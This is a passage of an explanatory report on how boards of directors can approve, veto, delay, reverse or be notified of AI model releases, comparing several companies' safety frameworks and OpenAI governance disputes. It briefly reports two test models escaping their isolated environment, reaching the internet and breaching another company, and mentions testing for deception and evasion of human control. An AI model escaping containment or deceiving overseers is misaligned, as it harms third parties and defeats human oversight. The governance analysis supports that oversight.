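# Board control over AI releases: approval, veto, reversal, delay and notification rights

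## Who normally decides that an AI model is released

An AI company releases a model when it gives the model to new users or opens it to new uses. A release may be as small as letting the company's own engineers work with a new model, or as large as making it available to anyone with an internet connection. In an ordinary company, the chief executive makes this decision or delegates it to another manager, and the board of directors supervises. A company can adopt different rules that require the board's approval, let the board veto, delay or reverse a release, or at least require management to notify the board. The effect of such rules depends on how far they depart from the ordinary arrangement.

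### The board and the people who work under it

A corporation's board of directors is the small group, elected by the stockholders, that answers for the corporation's conduct. The rules for boards depend on where the company incorporates. Delaware's rules matter most here because so many American companies incorporate there, including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board has one or more members, who must be human beings but need not own stock. The central rule, section 141(a), is that the directors manage the business or direct the people who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding charter) provides otherwise.

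Stockholders do not share that authority. According to a law text on Open Casebook, they do not run the business. A stockholder who dislikes a planned launch has no vote on it but can vote for other directors at the next election.

Directors of a large company are mostly part-timers with other jobs, so they mostly direct the company and leave the daily work to its officers, meaning the chief executive and the other senior managers appointed to named posts. Section 142 leaves the officers' titles and duties to the bylaws (the company's internal rulebook) or to a board resolution. Delaware law therefore doesn't list what a chief executive may decide alone. Each company's own documents settle that, usually in general terms. *The Delaware Way*, an official explainer from the State of Delaware, describes the directors' task as managing the corporation or overseeing its management, and a board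 may properly choose to oversee.

The statute requires the board to act on certain matters, such as mergers, but not on product launches, and for this purpose an AI model is a product like any other. Unless a document provides otherwise, management therefore decides whether to launch a model. This authority is delegated, so a board that has left launches to the chief executive can pass a resolution to decide the next one itself, provided the charter and bylaws allow it.

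Boards also delegate work to committees of their own members. Under Delaware law, a committee can have one or more directors and can use nearly all of the board's powers, as far as the bylaws or a board resolution allow. The few exceptions include changing the bylaws and approving most matters that the statute sends to the stockholders. Releasing a model falls under neither exception, so a board may leave the whole subject to a safety committee. OpenAI has such a committee, the Safety and Security Committee. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI reported that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model and would continue to receive reports on later models and on monitoring after release, none of which requires the committee to vote on a launch.

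### Four steps of a decision

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps to explain why organisations survive when the people who take the decisions do not bear most of the resulting gains and losses. This division is more exact than the phrase "the board oversees management", which is too loose to draft from.

| Step | What happens | In a model release |
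|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Someone generates a proposal for using the organisation's resources | A product or research team proposes to launch a model on a given date |
| Ratification | Someone chooses which proposals go ahead | Someone with authority answers yes or no |
| Implementation | Someone carries out the chosen proposals | Engineers switch on access |
| Monitoring | Someone measures how the decision-makers performed and rewards them accordingly | Someone checks how the model behaved and whether the people who launched it judged well |

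The same people usually initiate and implement a decision. Fama and Jensen called these two steps "decision management", and called ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argue that organisations whose managers do not bear the main financial consequences of their decisions separate the two, so that nobody has exclusive management and control of the same decision.

The argument for leaving decision management low in the organisation is that engineers who have spent months training and testing a model know things about it that they cannot fully convey in a memo to the board. But they and the executives above them may gain from a launch in ways that the owners do not, which is the argument for putting control elsewhere.

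In Fama and Jensen's account, the board of a large corporation hires, fires and pays the senior managers, and keeps the right to ratify and monitor major policy initiatives. It delegates most decision management and many control functions, so officers ratify most of what the company does. Fama and Jensen give no test for when an initiative is major enough to go to the board, so someone has to decide which AI releases qualify. A company's first model able to help with weapons design surely would, while the fourth update of a chatbot in a year probably would not.

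In this scheme, a board fits naturally at two stages, ratification and monitoring. Rights to approve, forbid or postpone a release belong to ratification, and the right to be told what management has decided belongs to monitoring. A right to overturn a decision is ratification exercised after management has already said yes. Boards are poorly suited to initiation and implementation, which demand detailed knowledge that part-time directors lack.

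The theory fits AI releases imperfectly. Fama and Jensen focused on protecting "residual claimants", the people who receive whatever remains after an organisation has paid everyone it owes. In a corporation, these are the stockholders. A dangerous model can injure people who own no stock, so a board that protects stockholders' interests perfectly might still approve its release. Fama and Jensen also expected a company's own managers to be the most influential directors, because they hold the information, and outside directors to arbitrate when managers disagree. If every senior manager wants the launch, outside directors have no disagreement to arbitrate. Fama and Jensen support their thesis by comparing how corporations, partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits arrange their decisions, but they don't measure how often boards catch bad decisions.

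### Kinds of release

Ratification also requires a definite event, and "release" can refer to several. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguished six levels of access to an AI system: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based or API, downloadable, and fully open. With hosted access, the developer runs the model and people use it through something like a website. An API lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Solaiman wrote that keeping a system closed may limit some risks but also concentrates power in the company that holds it.

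For a board the useful distinctions come down to four kinds of release:

- Internal deployment: the company's own staff start using the model for real work.
- Limited access: a chosen group outside the company gets it, such as selected customers or testers.
- General access through a service: anyone who signs up can use it, while the model stays on computers that the developer controls.
- Publication of the weights: the developer posts the numbers that training produced, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer.

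The last kind differs sharply from the others in how much control the developer keeps. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the argument for a controlled interface, which lets the developer enforce its rules of use, monitor use and revoke access. A developer that has published weights can do none of this with copies already downloaded. The phrase "open source" is also ambiguous. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) it covers Solaiman's last two levels, so it may mean that the public gets everything, including the training data, or only some components, usually the weights and the architecture. A rule that refers to "open-source release" without mentioning the weights could therefore lead to a dispute about which releases it covers.

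Internal deployment is the kind of release drafters are most likely to overlook. It falls under "fully closed" on Solaiman's gradient because nobody outside the company has access. OpenAI now treats it as a separate stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, practical use by employees, and wider availability outside the company. A model must go through a safety review before it advances to the next stage.

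Harm can also occur before any of the four. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that in the summer of 2026, two models OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached another company, Hugging Face. Because this happened during a test, even a strict rule about releases would probably not have covered it.

### Safety frameworks and evidence packages

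Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test models for severe risks and decide whether to release them. Laws now call for these documents too. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, among other rules. The severe risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. OpenAI tests a model, assigns it a risk tier, applies safeguards based on that tier, and then judges the remaining risk. If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection. If the risk is acceptable, the company may approve internal use and deployment, and it records its reasons along with foreseeable conditions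 under which they might no longer hold.

When OpenAI announced that document in May, it kept its older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The April 2025 version of the framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, and to AI agents for internal use that substantially advance the state of the art. An existing model can come back under review if the ways people can use it change significantly, such as when its weights are released, or if an update turns out much more capable than expected.

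The evidence package that a board receives about a proposed release generally consists of test results, a description of safeguards and a recommendation. Under the same policy, OpenAI prepares two reports with most of this content. Its Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests for dangerous abilities, with any observations that affect how to read them. Its Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, and the evidence of how well those protections work. It also estimates the remaining risk and notes any important limits in the information. OpenAI treats any one round of capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. A model may therefore have dangerous abilities that the tests did not find.

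Both reports go first to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members serve one-year terms, rather than to the board. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. Its recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the policy defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership decides whether to deploy and accepts any remaining risk. It also appoints the group's members and can decide without them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the process and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision if necessary.

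In Fama and Jensen's terms, OpenAI's chief executive ratifies release decisions, while the board monitors them and can intervene at a late stage. Proposal and approval are partly separate below board level, since the team proposing a launch does not approve it. But the chief executive appoints the people who advise on that approval.

Management can also decide against releasing a model. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from public release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised. The CBS News report mentions no board vote. Directors may have been involved privately, but under the written policy one would expect an executive to announce and explain the decision.

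### An invented company

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial returns, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

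The following example uses an invented company, Larkmoor, and its figures don't come from any real developer. Larkmoor is a Delaware public benefit corporation that trains large AI models and sells access to them. Its board has seven directors, three of whom form its safety committee. The directors receive an evidence package ten days before a model's planned launch. Each day of delay costs Larkmoor 10 million dollars.

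Suppose Larkmoor's charter, bylaws and policies contain nothing about releases. The chief executive sets a launch for the 20th of the month, and the directors receive the package on the 10th. On the 13th a committee member asks for one more test, which takes a week. If the chief executive agrees, the result arrives on the 20th and the launch can still go ahead that day. If the request had come on the 19th, the result would have arrived on the 26th, and the six-day delay would have cost 60 million dollars. The chief executive could also refuse the request on either date and launch on the 20th. To stop the launch, the directors would have to meet and vote to take the decision back before the 20th.

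## Working out which right a board holds

Suppose Larkmoor's directors find no rule about releases in the company's documents and adopt one: "The safety committee has final say over major releases." Nobody could tell from this rule whether the chief executive may launch a model on the 20th if the committee has not met by then, or whether the committee may withdraw it on the 21st. Five questions reveal what such a clause leaves open, whether it appears in a charter, a committee's written mandate or a published safety framework.

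### The five questions

The first step is to find the words that make something depend on the board, such as a vote, an objection or a notice. Headings and committee names don't count. The next step is to answer the questions below from those words. If the text doesn't answer a question, the answer to record is "not stated", even if the sensible answer seems obvious.

1. Who must act first? If a release can't go ahead until the board votes for it, the board holds affirmative approval. If management can decide alone and the board has to step in, the right is something weaker.
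2. What happens if nobody acts? Imagine that no director opens the evidence package. Under affirmative approval the model stays where it is, and under a veto it goes out. This question catches clauses that use the word "approve" but treat silence as consent, which in practice gives the board a veto with a deadline.
3. Does the board use the right before or after release? Check two dates, the day management decides and the day users get the model, because they may be weeks apart.
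4. Does it end? A stop that expires without a further vote comes from a delay right. A deadline for objecting is a separate matter: a veto that the board must use within five days is still a veto.
5. Must management obey? If the chief executive may hear the board's objection and launch anyway, the board has a right to speak and nothing more.

The last question separates the five rights from consultation, in which management must ask for the board's view before deciding but may disregard it. Consultation gives directors slightly more than notification does, because they hear of the proposal before it is settled.

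| Right | Who must act first | If the board does nothing | When the board uses it | Does the stop end? | Must management obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative approval | The board, by voting yes | No release | Before release | Only when the board votes yes | Yes |
| Veto | Management decides, then the board must object | Release goes ahead | Before release | No, unless the board lifts it | Yes |
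| Delay right | Management decides, then the board must postpone | Release goes ahead on schedule | Before release | Yes, on a date or when stated conditions are met | Yes, until the delay ends |
| Reversal right | Management decides, then the board must overturn the decision | The decision stands | After the decision, whether or not the model is out | No, unless the board changes its mind | Yes |
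| Notification right | Management, by telling the board | Release goes ahead | Before or after release, as the clause provides | There is no stop | It must give the notice |
| Consultation | Management, by asking the board | Release goes ahead once management has asked | Before the decision | There is no stop | It must ask, but may ignore the answer |

A veto and a reversal right can be hard to tell apart. If Larkmoor's chief executive decides on the 12th to launch a model on the 20th, the board can use either right to stop the launch before it happens. By the 21st the board can no longer use a veto, but a reversal right that extends past launch still lets it order the model's withdrawal. If a clause gives the board only the power to "reverse" a decision, it is unclear how long the board has to act, so the drafter should state the period.

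The "final say" clause could mean any of several rows in the table. Suppose the committee can't meet until the 23rd:

- If the clause means affirmative approval, the launch waits. A yes on the 23rd costs Larkmoor three days, or 30 million dollars.
- If it means a veto, the model went out on the 20th and the vote comes too late.
- If it means a reversal right, the committee can still withdraw a model that users have had for three days, unless Larkmoor has published the weights.

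A delay right would not have helped either, because the committee would have had to use it before the 20th. If the committee had met on the 13th and imposed a seven-day delay, the launch would have moved to the 27th, at a cost of $70 million, and then gone ahead without another vote.

Many clauses give the board more than one right. If directors must receive the evidence package ten days before launch and may then postpone the launch by a week, they hold a notification right and a delay right. Classifying each right separately is safer, because management could breach one while respecting the other. If management launches without sending the package, it breaches the notification right even if no director would have asked for a delay.

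### Wording that misleads

"Oversight" is probably the least informative word in these documents. Microsoft, for example, uses it both for a check on particular releases and for general supervision by directors. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes a "central pre-release oversight process" that checks whether the company has dealt with the risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists "board oversight", alongside internal audit, among the company's general corporate procedures, but does not mention any step there for the board to take before a launch.

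The meaning of "review" varies even more. Under the heading "Pre-deployment review", Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires certain deployments to wait until an internal body accepts the remaining risk, which is affirmative approval. In Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, research and product teams review the assessment of remaining risk before someone else decides, so on the wording their role is closest to consultation. In Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, senior leaders review a report on a model's safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision", so the review is a stage in the decision itself.

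Phrases like "final say" show who decides last, but not what happens if that person does nothing. Microsoft's executives "make the final decision" on a recommendation to deploy a model, so they hold an approval right. OpenAI's board also has the final say, but only through its right to reverse leadership's decisions.

Press reports have called that reversal right a "veto". Both rights let the board overrule management's choice, but a veto must be used before launch, while the reversal right can also be used afterwards. A reader who takes the word literally may assume that the board can't act after launch. A drafter who copies it into a contract, expecting OpenAI's arrangement, could end up with a right that expires on launch day.

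Advisory bodies cause a similar confusion, because a group with "safety" in its name and a formal place in the process can look like a decision-maker. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group fails the fifth question, since leadership can decide without it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the group. That change would make the group's advice binding on management, but it would not change the board's own rights.

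### The release rules of five companies

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026, and Meta published version 2 of its framework on 7 April. Microsoft's framework is from February 2026. Amazon's framework is undated, but *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier*, a report on one of the company's models, connects it to commitments announced at the 2025 Paris summit on AI. In October 2025, Amazon still referred readers to the framework in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which companies describe their safety practices. The table gives the operative words in these four documents. xAI's framework needs separate handling and follows at the end.

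| Company | Operative words | Deciding body | Company's board of directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable" | An unnamed "governance function" | Not mentioned |
| Meta | "approve the model for deployment" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Oversees product and regulatory compliance |
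| Microsoft | "make the final decision" | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Appears only in the phrase "board oversight" |
| Amazon | "go/no-go decision" | "Senior leadership" | Not mentioned in the governance rules |

None of these rules gives a board of directors a right over a particular release. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon assign the decision to managers, and Google DeepMind doesn't identify who makes it.

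The second question is easiest to answer for Google DeepMind's rule. "Only after" means that deployment can't proceed if nobody responds, so somebody holds a right of affirmative approval. It's unclear who holds it. Google DeepMind states that it has clearly defined responsibilities and allocated them across all levels of the organisation, but its governance section, a single short paragraph, doesn't set out the allocation. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section "thin". In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that the company establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer.

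The framework doesn't give the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, the power to approve releases, and it doesn't identify the body that has that power. Another passage says that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates to the framework, and those bodies might include Alphabet's board. But the power to review changes to a policy doesn't include power over the launches made under it.

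Two passages in Meta's rule give different answers to the first question. Meta writes in one place that the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk will decide whether to ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve deployment. In its section on accountability, Meta writes that deployment follows consultation with relevant teams and happens "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". If the Director approves a model while the Chief AI Officer is away, the launch can go ahead only under the first wording. The Chief AI Officer supervises the Director, so the two would probably resolve the disagreement themselves. A board that copied this wording for its own committee and chair might find that harder.

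At Microsoft, the officers receive the test results and a recommendation, which must make the case that safeguards have brought the model down to low or medium risk, that its added benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy it securely. The officers must also judge whether the people who prepared the recommendation tried in good faith to find out what the model can do. The words "or their delegates" let the officers pass the final decision to people whose rank the framework doesn't specify.

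Amazon also leaves the decision-maker somewhat vague. When a model exceeds one of Amazon's danger thresholds, the testing team reports to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president for the team that developed the model. "Senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and takes part in deciding whether to launch the model. Amazon doesn't define "senior leadership" or say whether it includes the three recipients. If it does, the executive whose team built the model helps approve its launch, and Fama and Jensen's separation between proposing and approving is incomplete.

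Most of these rules also have triggers, and a right that covers only some releases should be described more narrowly. Google DeepMind requires acceptance by its governance function once a model has reached one of its defined capability levels, such as being able to help people with few resources cause a chemical or biological attack. It considers the deployment risk acceptable if a model has reached none of these levels. Internal use needs the same acceptance only when the use is high-risk, such as automating AI research, and the model has reached a level for research ability or for evading human control. Amazon promises not to publicly deploy a model that exceeds a threshold without appropriate safeguards, but this doesn't cover use by its own staff. Meta counts use by its personnel as deployment, but says some of its requirements don't apply to every type of deployment.

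All four companies promise not to do certain things, but these promises are not delay rights. Microsoft, for example, undertakes to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, until better methods exist. This resembles a delay right because it includes a stop and a condition for ending it, but no director can call the pause under the framework. The executives who decide on deployment also judge whether the safeguards are good enough.

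A company can also change such promises by revising its framework, even if the deciding body hasn't changed its view of any model. The 2025 version of Meta's framework listed "Do not release" as the measure for a high-risk model and "Stop" for a critical one. The 2026 version replaces these with "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations", so Meta can now proceed in both cases once it has validated enough protection. Meta says the Director and the Chief AI Officer confirm updates to the framework, and it describes no board vote on them.

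Meta and Microsoft do mention their boards. Meta writes that its directors provide oversight of "product and regulatory compliance", and Microsoft's phrase is even shorter. For both companies, the answer to all five questions is "not stated". On this wording the directors don't even have a notification right, since nothing obliges management to tell them that a given model is about to launch. They may well hear of it anyway, and they keep whatever general authority company law and the charter give them. A committee mandate or bylaw could also contain a release right that the public framework omits, so someone checking one of these companies should ask for those documents before concluding that the board has no right.

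xAI, the developer of the Grok models, issued its latest version on 30 June 2026. In its account of its approach, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) sorts the behaviours it tests for into three groups: potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses. The scope statement in the previous version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), covers risks from malicious use and from loss of control. These passages concern what the company examines. They don't identify who authorises a launch, so they support no claim that xAI's board holds a release right, or that it lacks one.

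For xAI, it is also unclear which company's board holds the right. Swift (2026) reports in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* that SpaceX's filing for its stock offering disclosed legal and regulatory risks around Grok. The directors with authority over a Grok release may therefore sit on SpaceX's board, so a clause that refers to "the board" should name the company.

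## Requiring the board's approval before release

Suppose Larkmoor replaces its "final say" clause with a plainly worded approval right: "Nobody may release a model until the safety committee has voted to approve the release." The chief executive can no longer launch on the 20th just because nobody objected. Everyone involved must now be able to tell whether the committee has voted, and Delaware law has definite rules for determining that.

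### What counts as a vote

Under Section 141 of the Delaware Code, a board can approve a release only by voting at a meeting or by having every director consent in writing. If five of Larkmoor's seven directors reply "fine by me" to an email about a launch, the board has not approved it.

A meeting of the full board needs a quorum, which is a majority of the total number of directors unless the charter or bylaws require more. The bylaws can also set a lower quorum, down to a third of the total, unless the charter prohibits it. A proposal passes if a majority of the directors present vote for it, unless the charter or bylaws require more votes. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a no vote. If four directors attend and two vote yes, one votes no and one abstains, the proposal fails.

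A committee's quorum is a majority of the directors then serving on it, but the company's documents can raise that figure or lower it to as little as a third. The numbers below are for Larkmoor with every seat filled.

| How the directors act | Fewest who must take part | Fewest yes votes |
|---|---|---|
| Full board meeting, ordinary quorum | 4 of 7 | 3 |
| Full board meeting, lowest quorum the bylaws can set | 3 of 7 | 2 |
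| Committee meeting, ordinary quorum | 2 of 3 | 2 |
| Committee meeting, lowest permitted quorum | 1 of 3 | 1 |
| Written consent of the full board | 7 of 7 | 7 |
| Written consent of the committee | 3 of 3 | 3 |

One director can also end up approving a launch alone in other ways. If two members of a three-member committee resign, the statute's wording would let the remaining member act alone, because the quorum depends on how many members are serving. A committee can create a subcommittee of one and give it all the committee's powers, unless the charter, the bylaws or the board's resolution prevents this. A drafter who wants at least two directors to agree on every launch should set a minimum number of yes votes and forbid subcommittees.

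Section 141 of Delaware's corporation statute does not require any minimum notice for board meetings, as the law firm DLA Piper confirms, so the company has to write its own rule. If Larkmoor's bylaws allow meetings at a day's notice, a chief executive with the power to call one could send out the evidence package on the 10th and hold the vote on the 11th, before anyone has read it. Distance is less of a problem, because directors can attend by telephone or video as long as everyone can hear each other.

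Directors can approve a release by written consent without meeting, but every member must agree, so one director who refuses or doesn't reply can block it. A board with too few directors for a quorum can't act by written consent either. In *Applied Energetics v. Farley*, a Delaware case, the only remaining director on a three-seat board could not validly issue himself 25 million shares by signing a consent alone. DLA Piper recommends written consent for routine matters, such as stock option grants, when directors' schedules conflict. Launching a dangerous model is not routine, and directors who sign separately may never hear each other's doubts. The charter or bylaws can restrict written consent, so Larkmoor could require a meeting for every release vote.

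### Which releases need a vote

The word "release" in Larkmoor's clause could cover a new flagship model or a small update to a chatbot. A drafter has to decide which of the following events need a vote:

- A new model. This looks like the easy case, but a company chooses its own model names and version numbers. The drafter should define a new model by the training run that produced it.
- A new checkpoint, which is a saved version of a model after further training. Users may see the same name on the website while the model underneath has become more capable.
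- Wider access, such as moving from a few selected customers to anyone who signs up, or from there to publishing the weights.
- Weakened safeguards. If a company loosens the filter that blocks questions about pathogens, the risk rises even though the model hasn't changed at all.
- Internal use, which a clause about "launches" would probably miss.

Many companies use a capability threshold in place of such a list. OpenAI's policy, as quoted by the news site CyberScoop, applies to a new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. In 2023, OpenAI also wrote that it would prioritise safety testing on models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time. A company can defend a trigger based only on capability as a way to concentrate effort, but such a trigger would miss a model somewhat behind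 the frontier that reaches far more users than any earlier one. The drafter can cover that case by adding a trigger for wider access.

### Evidence, time and conditions

The directors also need something to vote on. OpenAI's two reports, on capabilities and safeguards, are a reasonable starting point for an evidence package. A drafter should add a few requirements that make the package harder to shade:

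- the exact version proposed for release, with test results for that version;
- a comparison with the last version the committee approved;
- the gaps in the testing that the testers know about;
- any objection from the people who ran the tests, in their own words;
- the original record of any decision by another body that reviewed the model.

The drafter should then bar any vote until every item has arrived. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model. The allegation concerns publication, so OpenAI's directors may have seen assessments that the public has not. But documents could also be missing from a board's package, and a written list makes it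 easy for a director to spot what is missing.

The board's reading period should start on the day the complete package arrives. Larkmoor's ten-day period allows time for an extra week-long test if a director asks for it early enough, but a five-day period would not.

Approval can also carry conditions. The committee might approve a launch on condition that the head of testing confirms, after a retest, that a filter blocks 99 per cent of a set of dangerous requests. If the condition were only "subject to adequate safeguards", without a threshold or a named person to confirm it, management would in practice decide when it had been met.

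Delaware law lets a director give conditional approval by signing a written consent that takes effect on a later date or when a specified event occurs, within 60 days. The signer must still be a director at that time and can revoke the consent until then. Because written consent must be unanimous, any one of Larkmoor's three committee members could cancel the approval alone before it takes effect. If the committee had approved the launch at a meeting, a member who changed their mind would need to persuade another to reverse it.

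The 60-day limit does not apply to an approval voted at a meeting, and section 141 sets no other expiry date. Unless the company's own rule sets one, management could rely in November on a vote from March, even if researchers had since found better ways to draw out the model's dangerous abilities. Larkmoor's rule therefore limits each approval to the tested version and ends it after 30 days if that version hasn't launched.

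### One launch and a year of twenty

The committee receives the package for Larkmoor's next model on the 10th, for a launch on the 20th. On the 12th the engineers finish a better checkpoint and want to release it instead. Since an approval covers only the tested version, they rerun the tests and deliver the results on the 19th. The committee's rule entitles it to ten days with the new package, but using them would move the launch to the 29th and cost $90 million. The members waive the extra time, two of them join a video call that evening, and both vote yes, so the model launches on the 20th.

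If the engineers had not mentioned the new checkpoint until the 17th, the results would have arrived on the 24th. Even with another waiver and a vote the same day, the launch would have slipped four days, at a cost of $40 million. Larkmoor could instead have launched the older version on time. The approval right gives the engineers a reason to tell the directors about changes early, but it also pressures the directors to waive their reading time when changes come late.

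Over a year, the directors' time becomes the bigger constraint. Suppose Larkmoor makes twenty releases, and each vote takes a committee member ten hours of reading and three hours of meetings. That comes to 260 hours per member, or six and a half working weeks. Sending every release to the full board would take 1,820 hours of directors' time. The review periods would total 200 days, so they would often overlap or follow one another without a break.

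Triggers reduce the load by sending only some releases to the committee.

| Type of release | Number in the year | When the committee must vote | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | 2 | Always | 2 |
| New checkpoint | 8 | When danger-test scores are 20% above the last approved version | 1 |
| Wider access | 5 | When the model moves to a broader kind of release | 1 |
| Changed safeguards | 2 | When the change weakens a safeguard the committee relied on | 1 |
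| Internal use | 3 | When the model will do work without a person checking each step | 1 |
| Total | 20 | | 6 |

Six votes take each member 78 hours, or about two working weeks. Management decides the other fourteen releases alone.

Whether a checkpoint triggers a vote can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose each of the eight checkpoints scores 4 per cent higher than the one before. If Larkmoor compared each checkpoint only with its predecessor, none would reach the 20 per cent trigger, although the last would score 37 per cent above the model the committee had approved. The fifth checkpoint, however, scores about 22 per cent above the approved model, so it goes to a vote when that model is the baseline.

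### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI have used something close to required approval, through a joint body rather than either company's board of directors. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes this body, the Deployment Safety Board, whose processes the two companies established in 2021. They agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model was first released or later deployed downstream, and they used the process for several models, including GPT-4. Microsoft called this a "review" and did not specify whether a model could be released without the Deployment Safety Board's approval.

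Accounts of events at OpenAI treat the joint board's approval as a requirement for release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors.

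These were different failures. In India, on this account, Microsoft went ahead without the approval it needed, and the directors who might have objected didn't know. With the enhancements, the joint board had made a decision, but the report of it that the directors received was wrong. A right to approve GPT-4 releases would not have protected OpenAI's directors from the second failure, because they could have voted yes relying on approvals that did not exist. They needed the joint board's own record, which is why Larkmoor's package includes the originals of other bodies' decisions. Section 141 protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, so the law alone gives them little reason to ask for the originals.

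The directors fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Toner later said on a podcast that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and misrepresented events at the company, "in some cases outright lying" (Fortune, 2024). In 2026, a federal court in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit business (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

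*Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Altman told Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that the company's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When Murati was asked in testimony whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, included Murati's account of this episode in a memo to the independent directors. But when questioned in October 2025, he said he didn't know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had opposed this. He had not spoken to the lawyer concerned.

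Altman denied the lawsuit's central charge, that he tried to "steal a charity," and said Musk had sought majority control of OpenAI for himself, according to testimony reported in Geo News' *OpenAI chief Altman says Elon Musk wanted control of ChatGPT maker* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports OpenAI's argument that Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor to his own AI company. Neither response addresses the GPT-4 approvals. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't settle what the joint board approved or what Altman told the directors.

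### Whether frequent votes become routine

Critics of approval rights can object that directors who vote on every release will soon stop examining any of them closely. Larkmoor's numbers make this plausible. If a committee member can spare 80 hours a year, they have four hours for each of twenty votes, less than half the time needed just to read a package. If only one release in twenty should be stopped, a member who always votes yes will be right 95 per cent of the time and may take this as a sign of good judgement.

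Narrow triggers keep the board's workload manageable. With six votes, the same 80 hours allow just over 13 hours each, enough to read the package and attend the meeting. But someone must decide which releases fall outside the triggers, and at Larkmoor that could be the same executive who wants to launch. Murati's testimony describes a dispute over this kind of decision, about whether a model had to go before the safety board.

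Larkmoor can keep the six-vote system if the people who want to launch no longer decide which releases need a vote. The head of testing, who reports to the committee on this subject, could classify each release and send doubtful cases to a vote. Directors could also check a few of the fourteen exempt releases each year. If the legal team believes a release is exempt, a lawyer should send the committee a signed explanation, so that the committee doesn't have to rely on the chief executive's account of the legal advice.

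## Blocking or delaying a release

Suppose Larkmoor's directors tire of frequent votes and replace the approval right with a veto: "The safety committee may forbid any release before it takes place." The chief executive, who previously had to wait for the committee's approval, can now set a launch date and proceed unless the committee acts first. To stop the launch, the committee must learn of it, meet, and vote against it before that date.

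### What a veto demands of directors

An approval right and a veto give opposite results when directors' votes are tied. If two of the three committee members attend a meeting and split one to one, a motion to approve the launch fails, and so does a motion to forbid it. The launch therefore goes ahead under a veto but not under an approval right.

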